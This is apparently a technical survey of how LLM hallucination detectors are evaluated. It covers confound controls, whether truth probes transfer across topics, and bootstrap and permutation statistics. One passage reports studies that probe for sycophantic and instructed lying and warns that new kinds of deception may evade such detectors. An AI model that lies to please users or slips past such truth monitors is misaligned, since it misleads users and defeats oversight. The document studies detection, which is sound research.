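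On RAGTruth, answer length and task are overlapping confounds. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that the hallucination rate of Llama 2 13B rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers to 85% in the longest. But summaries are the shortest answers, and this model hallucinated least on them. *Grounding Probes* tested answer length as a detector on each task separately and found an AUROC of 0.71 on questions but about 0.5 on summaries and overviews.

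### Running the controls

These controls need little work because they reuse the same labels and test set.

| Control | How to run it | Confound it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Per-topic scores | Calculate AUROC for each topic, or count only pairs from the same topic | Any difference between topics, including score offsets |
| Topic-only baseline | Score each output by the share of hallucinations on its topic in the training data | Uneven shares of hallucinations |
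| Length-only baseline | Score each output by its number of words | Longer or shorter hallucinations |
| Text-only baseline | Score the text without using activations | Telltale wording |
| Question-only baseline | Give the detector the question without the answer | Questions that are easy to recognise as difficult |

The detector's score should be compared with the best of these baselines rather than with 0.5, as Wang suggests for the probe on a randomly initialised network.

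The question-only baseline matters because a probe could learn which questions a model tends to get wrong without learning anything about the answers. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) propose a way to estimate this effect without human labelling in *Quantifying Self-Awareness of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They conclude that existing detectors rely heavily on information from the question, and that the advantage this gives them doesn't carry over to new domains.

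A high baseline shows only that a shortcut exists. Researchers can test whether a detector relies on it by holding the confound fixed and measuring how much the detector's score falls. *Grounding Probes* sorted answers into ten groups by length and compared only answers from the same group. Length alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.66 on the whole test set. The probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881 when answers were compared within groups, so the probe relied little on length.

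*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly tested its detector on four length groups, and the detector scored between 0.96 and 0.98 in each. It scored 0.87 on the longest tenth of the outputs, but there were only 31 of them.

Another option is to weight the test examples so that every topic has the same share of hallucinations. In the chemistry and geography example, each chemistry hallucination would get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and each correct chemistry answer a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The weights would be reversed for geography. Hallucinations would then make up half the total weight in each topic, and the AUROC of the topic-only detector would fall from 0.80 to 0.50. Weighting doesn't remove score offsets, so it can't replace per-topic scores.

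Offsets can also distort topic-held-out tests. If researchers train a separate probe for each held-out topic and then pool all the scores, differences between the probes' scales can lower the pooled AUROC. Averaging the per-topic AUROCs avoids this.

Per-topic scores have the disadvantage of small samples. GPT-4 hallucinated on about 4% of RAGTruth questions, so 150 test answers would contain about six hallucinations. Moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.17.

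## Whether one direction marks falsehood across topics

Some probes still fail on new topics after researchers have controlled for topic, format and length. A linear probe's weights *w* define a direction in activation space, and its score depends on how far an activation lies along that direction. The probe may fail because the model encodes falsehood along different directions in different domains, so a probe trained on geography doesn't work on medicine. It may also fail because all domains share one direction, but the probe was trained on narrow data in which other features predict the label just as well, so it didn't learn that direction.

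Varied training data might be enough for a detector to work on a new topic if one direction marks falsehood across topics, but if each topic has its own direction, the detector needs labelled examples from the new topic.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights:

$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

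The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within 0.013 of zero.

A made-up example shows what each explanation predicts. Suppose that on every topic, false statements differ from true ones by five standard deviations along that topic's direction, with equal noise in all directions. A probe trained on several topics uses the average of their directions. In the first pair of columns, the topics' directions are perpendicular. In the second pair, they share a small common component, so any two have a cosine of 0.12.

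| Topics in training | Cosine 0: AUROC on those topics | Cosine 0: AUROC on a new topic | Cosine 0.12: AUROC on those topics | Cosine 0.12: AUROC on a new topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Training on more topics helps a detector on a new topic only if the topics' directions share a component. The topic-specific parts then average out as topics are added, and the shared part remains. A low cosine between topics' directions is therefore weak evidence against a shared direction, since a cosine of 0.12 is enough to give an AUROC of 0.82 on a new topic after training on ten.

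### Evidence for separate directions

Lee and colleagues measured these cosines on supplied answers from TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking dialogues. Within a dataset, scoring each answer by its position along the direction of the mean shift between correct and hallucinated answers gave an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for a logistic regression on all the activation values. That single direction therefore provided about three-quarters of the logistic regression's gain over chance.

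The finding that detection falls to chance without this direction is less informative than it looks, because the same drop would happen on almost any dataset. Removing the direction gives the two classes the same average activation, and a logistic regression then can't do better than giving every example the same score.

The mean shifts of different datasets had an average cosine of 0.12, but when Lee and colleagues split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories, the cosine between the halves was 0.85. They conclude that different types of hallucination have different directions, and that dataset quirks are not the main reason the directions differ. However, the two halves also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers, so a dataset quirk would produce a high cosine between them too.

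A probe can fail when the answers come from a different source. In a pilot test with Qwen2.5 7B on 817 TruthfulQA examples, Lee and colleagues learned a direction from supplied answers and applied it to answers the model had generated. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance, whereas a probe on supplied answers had reached 0.943. The cosine between the supplied and generated directions was −0.095. The pilot covered one model and one dataset, and without a probe trained on the generated answers, we can't tell how much signal the activations for those answers contained.

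*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) used only generated answers. Three models of up to 8 billion parameters answered questions from seven datasets, and a language model judged the answers. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but transferred poorly between those sets and biology or mathematics. Most cosines between probe directions from different datasets were below 0.5, a loose threshold for "orthogonal", and the cosine between TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7.

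The paper's more direct test was to train a probe on six datasets and test it on the seventh. On every dataset, AUROC was substantially lower than for a probe trained on that dataset. A larger detector, which sent each input to some of 16 small neural networks, did no better. The paper also tested a direction that combined the six probes, with weights chosen using labels from the seventh dataset, and it still fell short of a probe trained on the seventh. Some shortfall could occur even if a shared direction exists, because a probe trained on the target dataset can also use features specific to that dataset. But if the shared part were large, training on six varied datasets should have helped more than it did.

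In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and found cosine similarities below 0.15 between the directions for school science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions partly aligned.

### Evidence for a shared direction

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that whether one direction marks falsehood across topics can depend on the size of the model. They compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In Llama 2 7B, the activations clustered by surface features, such as whether the statement contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for the two forms. In the 70B model, they separated along a common direction for both forms. Probes trained on both forms were more than 95% accurate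 on Spanish vocabulary in the 13B and 70B models, although translations have little in common with number comparisons.

They also considered cases where another feature predicts the label, such as how closely the things in a statement are associated, as Paris and France are. In a simplified version with two features, each feature is +1 or −1.

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 |
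| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 |

A mean-difference probe trained on the first two statements has the direction (2, 2), and one trained on the last two has (2, −2). These directions are perpendicular, and neither probe works on the other's statements because it gives them all a score of 0. Yet both pairs share a direction for truth, and a probe trained on all four statements has that direction, (2, 0). Two probes can therefore be perpendicular and fail to transfer even though the model has a shared direction for truth.

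A statement's probability can also stand in for its truth. For plain statements about Spanish words, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability that Llama 2 70B gave it was 0.95. For the negated versions it was −0.89, since the model can still give the highest probability to a word that makes the statement false, such as "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely final tokens in text that was neither true nor false. These probes were accurate on the plain Spanish statements and worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tended to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements did much better across the test sets, so they must have used something besides probability.

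In a newer test on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe also transferred from one topic to another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained the probe on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52". At layer 25, it had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about which country a city is in.

### Both kinds of direction in one model

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that both explanations are partly right, because a model has some directions that mark falsehood across many domains and others that do so in only one. Its main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B.

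The probes that transferred well between five types of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two types of lying. For sycophantic lying, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched. For expectation-inverted lying, a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted examples had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five types of truth, so it mostly ranked true and false statements in the wrong order. This reversal comes from the labels and matters little for hallucination detection, where a detector should flag a false statement whatever the prompt.

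A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each, about as well as the best probe for that domain. The researchers also extracted a series of perpendicular directions from the combined data. The first had an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00 on every domain. After removing the general directions, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance in the others.

The same study argues that the ordinary cosine is a poor way to compare probes. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along thousands of others, and weights on the others add to the cosine without affecting the scores. The proposed replacement, the Mahalanobis cosine, uses the covariance Σ of the test data:

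$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 30 and 1, and two probes have weights (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.80, because both scores depend mainly on the first coordinate.

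Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of those probes was trained on the test domain and ranks its examples almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores will also do well. The measure can't predict performance on a new topic, since it requires a probe trained on that topic. It does show that the low ordinary cosines in the other studies may exaggerate how different the probes are.

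### Why success on every training domain is not enough

The joint probe's success shows that one direction can separate true from false on new examples from all the domains the probe was trained on. In the made-up example, a probe trained on ten topics with perpendicular directions had an AUROC of 0.87 on all ten and 0.50 on an eleventh. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so a single direction can partly align with each of ten unrelated ones.

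Azizian and colleagues got a similar result but drew the opposite conclusion. Their probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse on each than a probe trained on that dataset alone, and about as well as a probe made by adding the weights of the seven separate probes. They take this as a sign that the seven directions are nearly perpendicular, because overlapping directions would have interfered when added. This argument is weaker than their test on a held-out dataset, because overlapping directions that agree would not interfere. Joint training should work on the training domains whether there is one shared direction or several nearly perpendicular ones, so this result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

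One can test whether a single direction marks falsehood across topics by leaving each domain in turn out of the joint training and testing the probe on it. But results on a handful of domains are weak evidence about the rest. If a probe passes on all eight held-out topics, and those topics are a random sample, it could still fail on up to 31% of topics at the 95% confidence level. Benchmark topics are rarely a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new kinds of deception may evade a detector trained on broad data.

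### Training on more varied topics

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, ran an early large test of varied training data, mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat. They first trained a logistic regression on TruthfulQA alone. Its accuracy was 82% on other TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%. Accuracy depends on the classifier's threshold, so some of the drop may come from scores shifting between datasets rather than from a wrong direction.

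They then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other kinds: short answers, summaries and sentence completion.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Mean-difference probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54% | 51% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69% | 70% |
| Same, plus the test dataset's own training examples and those of related datasets | 79% | 72% |

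Training on varied data raised accuracy on unseen tasks by 15 to 20 points. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so variety mattered much more than quantity. The last row suggests that the logistic regression also learned information specific to the test datasets, while the mean-difference probe learned mainly what all the datasets have in common. This fits the idea that general and specific directions coexist.

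An average accuracy of 70% is still low for a detector. If it were equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, its precision would be only 11% when 5% of answers are wrong. Accuracy also varied widely, from 59% on Natural Questions to 83% on science questions for the mean-difference probe. Language models wrote many of the wrong answers, so it is unclear how much of the shared signal comes from a shared writing style.

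*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) reports an even wider range for a detector of wrong steps in a model's reasoning. Trained on all its datasets but one, the detector had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.91, depending on which dataset was left out. Training on varied datasets helps on average, but only labelled examples from a new topic can show where in that range the detector falls for that topic.

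### A few labelled examples from the new topic

If examples are needed for testing anyway, some can be used for training. Armstrong and colleagues estimated a direction for each task from only 50 questions, each with its correct and wrong answers, and found no gain from using 100. The resulting detector performed modestly, with an AUROC of 0.69 on single question-answer pairs, compared with 0.58 for the probability of the answer.

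Lee and colleagues adapted Mistral 7B probes to a new dataset using 500 of its examples. The adapted probes had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for probes trained fully on that dataset. This is less than half of the way from chance (0.50) to 0.93, though they describe it as rapid recovery.

Both studies had ready-made wrong answers. If 2% of outputs are hallucinations, finding 50 means checking about 2,500. Writing false answers by hand takes less work, but the pilot result of 0.477 suggests that a direction learned from them may not generalize to the model's own mistakes.

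*A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes a way to adapt a detector to a new domain using only correct text from that domain. The detector is a probe that reads the activations of a separate observer model, and the researchers fine-tuned that model on the new text before training the probe again. With Gemma 2 9B, the probe's F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.89. The method still requires the probe's original labelled data.

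### Larger models and different prompts

Larger models probably make transfer easier, as Marks and Tegmark found. In Liu and colleagues' test on unseen tasks, the mean-difference probe's accuracy rose from 70% on the 7B Llama 2 model to 74% on the 13B one. It was 77% on Mistral 7B, so the choice of model can matter more than its size. Even on a 70B model, probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lying poorly. Their AUROC was 0.74 on the base version and 0.62 after the model was trained as a chat assistant. Someone who updates a model should therefore test the probe again, even if the topics stay the same.

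A new topic may also require harder reasoning. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder to check. A probe trained on statements that count the cities in a list of two had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause. For statements with two arithmetic operations, putting a question such as "Is the following correct?" before the statement improved transfer to city facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96 across several such prompts. But probes for simple facts that were trained without the question could do much worse when it was added, so the prompt has to be the same in training and in use.

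### Stricter thresholds

If transfer can't be improved, one option is to choose a threshold that accepts few wrong answers. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit. They trained on six datasets, tested on the seventh, and aimed to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. The table shows their averages, converted to shares of answers flagged, and the precision those shares would give if 10% of answers were wrong.

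| Threshold | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers flagged | Precision at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 66% | 48% | 13% |
| Standard conformal prediction | 75% | 44% | 16% |
| Version for several tasks | 91% | 76% | 12% |

The version for several tasks met the limit comfortably, but only by flagging three-quarters of the correct answers. The standard version met it on average, but in a fifth of the tests it accepted 47% or more of the wrong answers. Its guarantee holds only if the new answers resemble those used to set the threshold. When 10% of answers are wrong, flagging at random would give a precision of 10%, and none of the three thresholds does much better.

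## Bootstrap resampling and the uncertainty of a score

Many of the comparisons so far rest on AUROC differences of a few hundredths, and another sample of outputs would have given somewhat different scores. The bootstrap estimates how much the scores would vary between samples, using only the test set.

### The procedure

1. Take the *n* test examples, each with its label and the detector's score.
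2. Draw *n* of them at random with replacement, so that some examples appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the metric on this resample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Sort the results. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is a 95% confidence interval, and the standard deviation of the results is the standard error.

The test set stands in for the population it came from, so differences between resamples should resemble differences between test sets.

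The small example used earlier to explain AUROC had two hallucinations, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three correct outputs, with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3. Its AUROC was 0.83. A stratified bootstrap draws from each class separately, here two hallucinations and three correct outputs. There are only 4 × 27 = 108 equally likely resamples, so we can list them all. AUROC is 1 in the 51 resamples that lack the 0.6, the 0.8 or both, and it is 0 in one resample. The 95% interval runs from 0.33 to 1, so five examples are too few to tell whether this detector beats chance.

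The ordinary bootstrap ignores the labels and draws five examples with replacement from all five. About 9% of its resamples would contain only one class, which leaves AUROC undefined. Stratifying avoids this but fixes the prevalence, which is fine for AUROC. Precision and AUPRC depend on prevalence, so the ordinary version suits them better if the test set is a random sample of real outputs. With 10 hallucinations among 800 outputs, ordinary resamples would typically contain 4 to 17 hallucinations.

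Changing what step 2 draws changes which source of variation the interval covers.

| What each resample draws | Variation that the interval covers |
|---|---|
| Test examples, ignoring labels (ordinary) | Which outputs were in the test set, and how many were hallucinations |
| Test examples, by class (stratified) | Which outputs were in the test set, at a fixed prevalence |
| One set of test examples for two detectors (paired) | How the difference between the detectors depends on the outputs tested |
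| Whole prompts or documents | Which prompts were in the test set, if outputs from one prompt are alike |
| Whole topics | Which topics the researchers chose |
| Training examples, training a new probe each time | Which examples were available for training |

Resampling can't cover the random seed. Researchers have to train the detector or generate the answers again with other seeds and measure the spread.

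Li and colleagues drew 1,000 stratified resamples of each test set but reused the same generated answers, labels and trained detectors each time. They note that their interval leaves out variation from these sources. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also drew 1,000 resamples without retraining the probe. If the sources of variation are independent, their squared standard errors add, so standard errors of 0.03 from the test examples and 0.04 from the training data would give a total of 0.05.

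The number of resamples matters much less than the number of examples. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 resamples makes the ends of the interval slightly more stable but doesn't narrow it.

### The number of hallucinations

The Hanley–McNeil formula, a standard approximation from 1982, gives the standard error of an AUROC without any resampling. If *A* is the AUROC on *n*<sub>h</sub> hallucinations and *n*<sub>c</sub> correct outputs, then

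$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_h-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_h\,n_c}, \qquad Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A}, \quad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

*Q*<sub>1</sub> estimates the probability that two random hallucinations both score higher than one random correct output. *Q*<sub>2</sub> estimates the probability that one random hallucination scores higher than both of two random correct outputs. The table shows the formula's results for an AUROC of 0.80 on 800 examples.

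| Hallucinations | Correct outputs | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 0.016 | 0.77–0.83 |
| 80 | 720 | 0.030 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 10 | 790 | 0.085 | 0.63–0.97 |

When correct outputs are plentiful, the standard error at this AUROC is close to 0.27/√*n*<sub>h</sub>. Halving it therefore takes four times as many hallucinations. Adding an unlimited number of correct outputs to the last row would lower the standard error only from 0.085 to 0.084.

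Li and colleagues' intervals show the effect of test size on real detectors. The team kept 20% of each dataset for testing, which left 1,964 answers from TriviaQA, 154 from TruthfulQA and 33 from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The model was Llama 3.2 3B.

| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.75 (0.67–0.82) | 0.68 (0.45–0.87) |
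| SAPLMA | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) | 0.75 (0.68–0.82) | 0.78 (0.56–0.94) |
| Perplexity | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.56 (0.46–0.64) | 0.53 (0.30–0.77) |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.59 (0.50–0.68) | 0.87 (0.73–0.97) |

MIND's lead over SAPLMA is larger than the noise on TriviaQA, but the TruthfulQA results are too noisy to separate the two. The HumanEval column is of very little use for judging any of the four. Its AUROCs are all multiples of 1/230, allowing for ties, which fits a test set of 10 examples from one class and 23 from the other. The benchmark nevertheless gives HumanEval the same weight as a larger dataset when it averages scores for code.

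The formula can also be used to check published intervals. For SAPLMA on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.3 70B, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 0.751 with an interval of about ±0.023. They describe a test set of 20% of the data, which would be 327 examples. The formula gives ±0.053 for that size and ±0.024 for all 1,634 examples. Their interval for DRIFT on HaluBench also fits the full 500 examples, not a fifth of them. The intervals therefore seem to cover the whole datasets. That would be fine if each example's score came from a probe trained on other examples, as in cross-validation. If the intervals include examples that the probe trained on, the AUROCs are too high and the intervals too narrow.

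A wide interval can also make a real effect look absent. Darshan and colleagues tested whether wrong answers that a model repeats (Ghosts) are harder to detect than wrong answers that vary, when the detector uses only the steps by which a diffusion model builds a single answer. On TriviaQA, the gap in AUROC was 0.106 for LLaDA, with an interval from 0.033 to 0.178, and 0.035 for Dream, with an interval from −0.081 to 0.153. Dream's result isn't significant, but its interval doesn't rule out a gap as large as LLaDA's. Dream answered 200 prompts and produced about 30 Ghosts, while LLaDA answered 1,000 and produced about 390.

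### Recall and the false positive rate

Recall is a proportion of the hallucinations, so its standard error comes from the binomial formula:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n_h}}$$

Rateike and colleagues measured this spread directly by drawing ten test sets, each with 80 false statements, from a larger pool. The table compares the standard deviations they found with those given by the formula.

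| Detector on OPT | Layer | Recall | Binomial formula | Spread over ten draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20 | 0.74 | 0.049 | 0.041 |
| Classifier | 24 | 0.75 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| Left-plus-right scan | 20 | 0.61 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| Left-plus-right scan | 24 | 0.42 | 0.055 | 0.146 |
| Two-tailed scan | 20 | 0.73 | 0.049 | 0.200 |
| Two-tailed scan | 24 | 0.69 | 0.052 | 0.096 |

Ten draws give only a rough standard deviation. If the true value were 0.049, the measured one would usually fall between 0.027 and 0.071, so the classifier's figures agree with the binomial formula, but three of the four scan results do not. The formula assumes that the detector flags each false statement independently, whereas a scan flags whole groups and misses many false statements at once if it selects the wrong group. Someone reporting a scan's recall therefore needs repeated test sets, because the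 formula can understate the error by a factor of four.

The spread over draws measures the uncertainty of a single test on 800 statements. The average of ten draws is more certain, with a standard error of about 0.013 for the classifier at layer 20. But all ten draws come from the same pool of statements about cities, so more draws can't make the average more reliable than the pool.

The false positive rate follows the same formula with *n*<sub>c</sub> in place of *n*<sub>h</sub>, so its estimate is usually more precise when hallucinations are rare. Very low rates are still hard to estimate. With 720 correct outputs, a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flags only the seven highest-scoring ones. The threshold then depends on those few outputs, and its true false positive rate could be between about 0.5% and 2.0%.

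This uncertainty carries over to recall at that threshold. For example, if a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 and its scores for correct and hallucinated outputs follow bell curves of equal width, its recall is 13% at a false positive rate of 1%, but 8% at 0.5% and 19% at 2%. With only 100 correct outputs, a single output sets the threshold. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty if it recalculates the threshold in every resample. But no resample can contain a correct output that scores higher than the highest one in the test set, so the interval may be too narrow.

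A detector that raises no false alarms in a test doesn't have a false positive rate of zero. The highest rate that would still produce no false alarms in 5% of tests is

$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n_c} \approx \frac{3}{n_c}$$

When a detector raises no false alarms in a test, the bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in its false positive rate, because every resample also has no false alarms and the interval is 0 to 0. If the test had 100 correct outputs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3%. For a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations, precision in the test was 100%, but with a 3% false positive rate and 1% prevalence it would be 21%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 correct outputs without a false alarm.

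The same thing happens with a perfect AUROC. One of Hussain and Kantarcioglu's methods scored 1.00 on HaluEval and MedHallu, which they attribute to the wording of the supplied answers. Both bootstrap intervals run from 1.00 to 1.00, but this reflects how the bootstrap works, not certainty about the method.

### Comparing two detectors on the same examples

Two detectors usually take the same test, and some test sets are easy for both. The paired bootstrap uses this. Each resample goes to both detectors, and the interval covers the difference between their scores. If the two scores have correlation ρ across test sets, then

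$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}}^2 = \text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\,\text{SE}_2$$

In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) applied bootstrap resampling to detectors that read only text, using 2,000 HaluEval answers per task and 2,000 resamples. The top detector on all three tasks combined a measure of text similarity with NLI, a model that judges whether the source supports the answer. NLI alone came second on dialogue and summaries.

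| Task | Leader's AUROC | Runner-up's AUROC | Difference | 95% interval of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.873 | 0.821 | 0.052 | 0.032 to 0.073 |
| Dialogue | 0.749 | 0.713 | 0.036 | 0.015 to 0.057 |
| Summaries | 0.574 | 0.567 | 0.007 | −0.009 to 0.022 |

On dialogue, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives each detector an interval of about ±0.02, and the two intervals overlap slightly. The paired interval for their difference still excludes zero. Its width implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two estimates, which is plausible because NLI supplied 90% of the combined score. On summaries, Faujdar and Kadvani decline to name a best method.

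Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two detectors perform equally well. Hussain and Kantarcioglu concluded that SAPLMA (0.751) and DRIFT (0.729) are statistically indistinguishable on TruthfulQA because their intervals overlap. Each score has a standard error of about 0.012. If the scores were uncorrelated, the difference of 0.022 would be 1.3 times its standard error, but with a correlation of 0.8 it would be 2.9 times. Their other results suggest that the difference is real, since SAPLMA beat DRIFT on this dataset for 11 of the 12 language models they tested. The 12 results aren't independent, because they use the same questions, but 11 wins would be unlikely if the methods were equally good.

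Studies that make many comparisons tend to find some differences by chance. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five models with a sixth, called jev, on five kinds of hallucination, making 25 comparisons. Each model reads a text and returns a verdict with a probability. If there were no real differences, 25 comparisons at the 5% level would produce 1.25 false findings on average. To account for this, they used the Holm correction, which sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

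On responses that break explicit instructions, pplx beat jev by 9.3 points of balanced accuracy, with a paired interval from 7.2 to 11.5. On factual contradictions it led by 3.9 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 6.4. Both differences remained significant after the correction. On contradictions of a source text, the difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 1.6. With both models right about 83% of the time there, this interval is narrow enough to rule out a large difference, unlike the Dream interval above.

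### Prompts, topics and training sets

The bootstrap treats the units it draws as independent. Claims from the same answer are not independent, because a model that has learned little about a person will get many claims about that person wrong. If each answer has *m* claims and any two claims from the same answer have a correlation of ρ, the squared standard error of an average is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent claims. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.9, so 600 claims are about as informative as 207 independent ones. Han and colleagues tested their claim-level probes on biographies of 30 people, so an interval for those scores should come from resampling people, not claims.

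Darshan and colleagues resampled prompts for a similar reason, since each prompt had three answers, but they kept the answers fixed. When they generated 18 answers per prompt instead of three, about 21% of the hallucinated questions switched between Ghost and Flickering. An interval from resampling prompts doesn't include this variation.

A score can vary far more with the choice of topics than with the choice of examples. Azaria and Mitchell's probes on OPT averaged 71% accuracy on six held-out topics, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Different methods of computing a confidence interval give very different intervals.

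| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Resample the 6,084 statements | 70%–72% |
| Resample the six topics | about 65%–77% |
| Student's *t*, treating the topics as a random sample | 62%–80% |
| Student's *t*, for the accuracy on one new topic | 46%–96% |

Resampling statements estimates how the probes would do on more statements about the same six topics, which few readers need to know. Resampling topics is more relevant, but with only six of them the interval is too narrow, because the bootstrap underestimates spread when the sample is small. The *t* interval allows for this. The last row applies to someone with a single new topic, and its interval is too wide to be useful. The standard deviation between topics is also very uncertain and could be anywhere from 5.5 to 22 points. A study with one test topic, such as the cities in Rateike and colleagues' test, provides no information about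 variation between topics.

Training data are another source of variation that intervals usually leave out. In the earlier made-up example of a mean-difference probe with 100 coordinates, training on five hallucinated and five correct examples gave an expected AUROC of 0.82. Even with an unlimited test set, the AUROC would vary from one training sample to another with a standard deviation of about 0.04. With 100 training examples of each class, the standard deviation would be about 0.002. So when a probe is trained on only a few hallucinations, its evaluation should repeat the training on several different samples.

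A bootstrap can measure how much a score depends on the training set by resampling that set and training a new probe each time. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, which can serve as test data. With five hallucinations, however, a resample contains only 3.4 different ones on average, so the new probes will be somewhat worse than the original.

### Narrow intervals around misleading numbers

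When a test set is confounded, more data narrow the bootstrap interval around a score that measures the wrong quantity. In the chemistry and geography example, the topic-only detector had an AUROC of 0.80. The interval is about 0.74 to 0.86 with 100 outputs per topic, and 0.79 to 0.81 with 10,000. The larger sample makes the score look more trustworthy, but the score still measures only the difference in prevalence between the topics.

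The partly circular gap between Ghosts and Flickering errors is a real example. For LLaDA on TriviaQA, Darshan and colleagues measured a gap of 0.457 in AUROC, with an interval from 0.429 to 0.485. When they scored the answers by overall differences in wording instead of by disagreement, the gap shrank to 0.126, far below the interval.

This problem may also affect the smaller gaps. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, LLaDA's gap was 0.083 when the score measured differences in meaning, and the interval excluded zero. When half of 18 answers were used to form the groups and the other half to compute the score, the gap fell to 0.019 and was positive in only 76% of the random splits. This check used only 50 prompts, so it is noisy. The gap held up on the other two datasets.

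### Shuffling labels

A permutation test checks whether a score could arise by chance. It shuffles the labels many times, recomputes the score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of shuffled scores} \geq \text{real score})}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled the test labels 30 times and report the average AUROC, which was between 0.495 and 0.502 in every case. This doesn't tell us much, because shuffling the test labels gives an average near 0.5 for any fixed list of scores, whether the detector is good, useless or exploiting a shortcut. The spread of the shuffled scores is more informative. If there are no ties, their standard deviation is

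$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{n_h+n_c+1}{12\,n_h\,n_c}}$$

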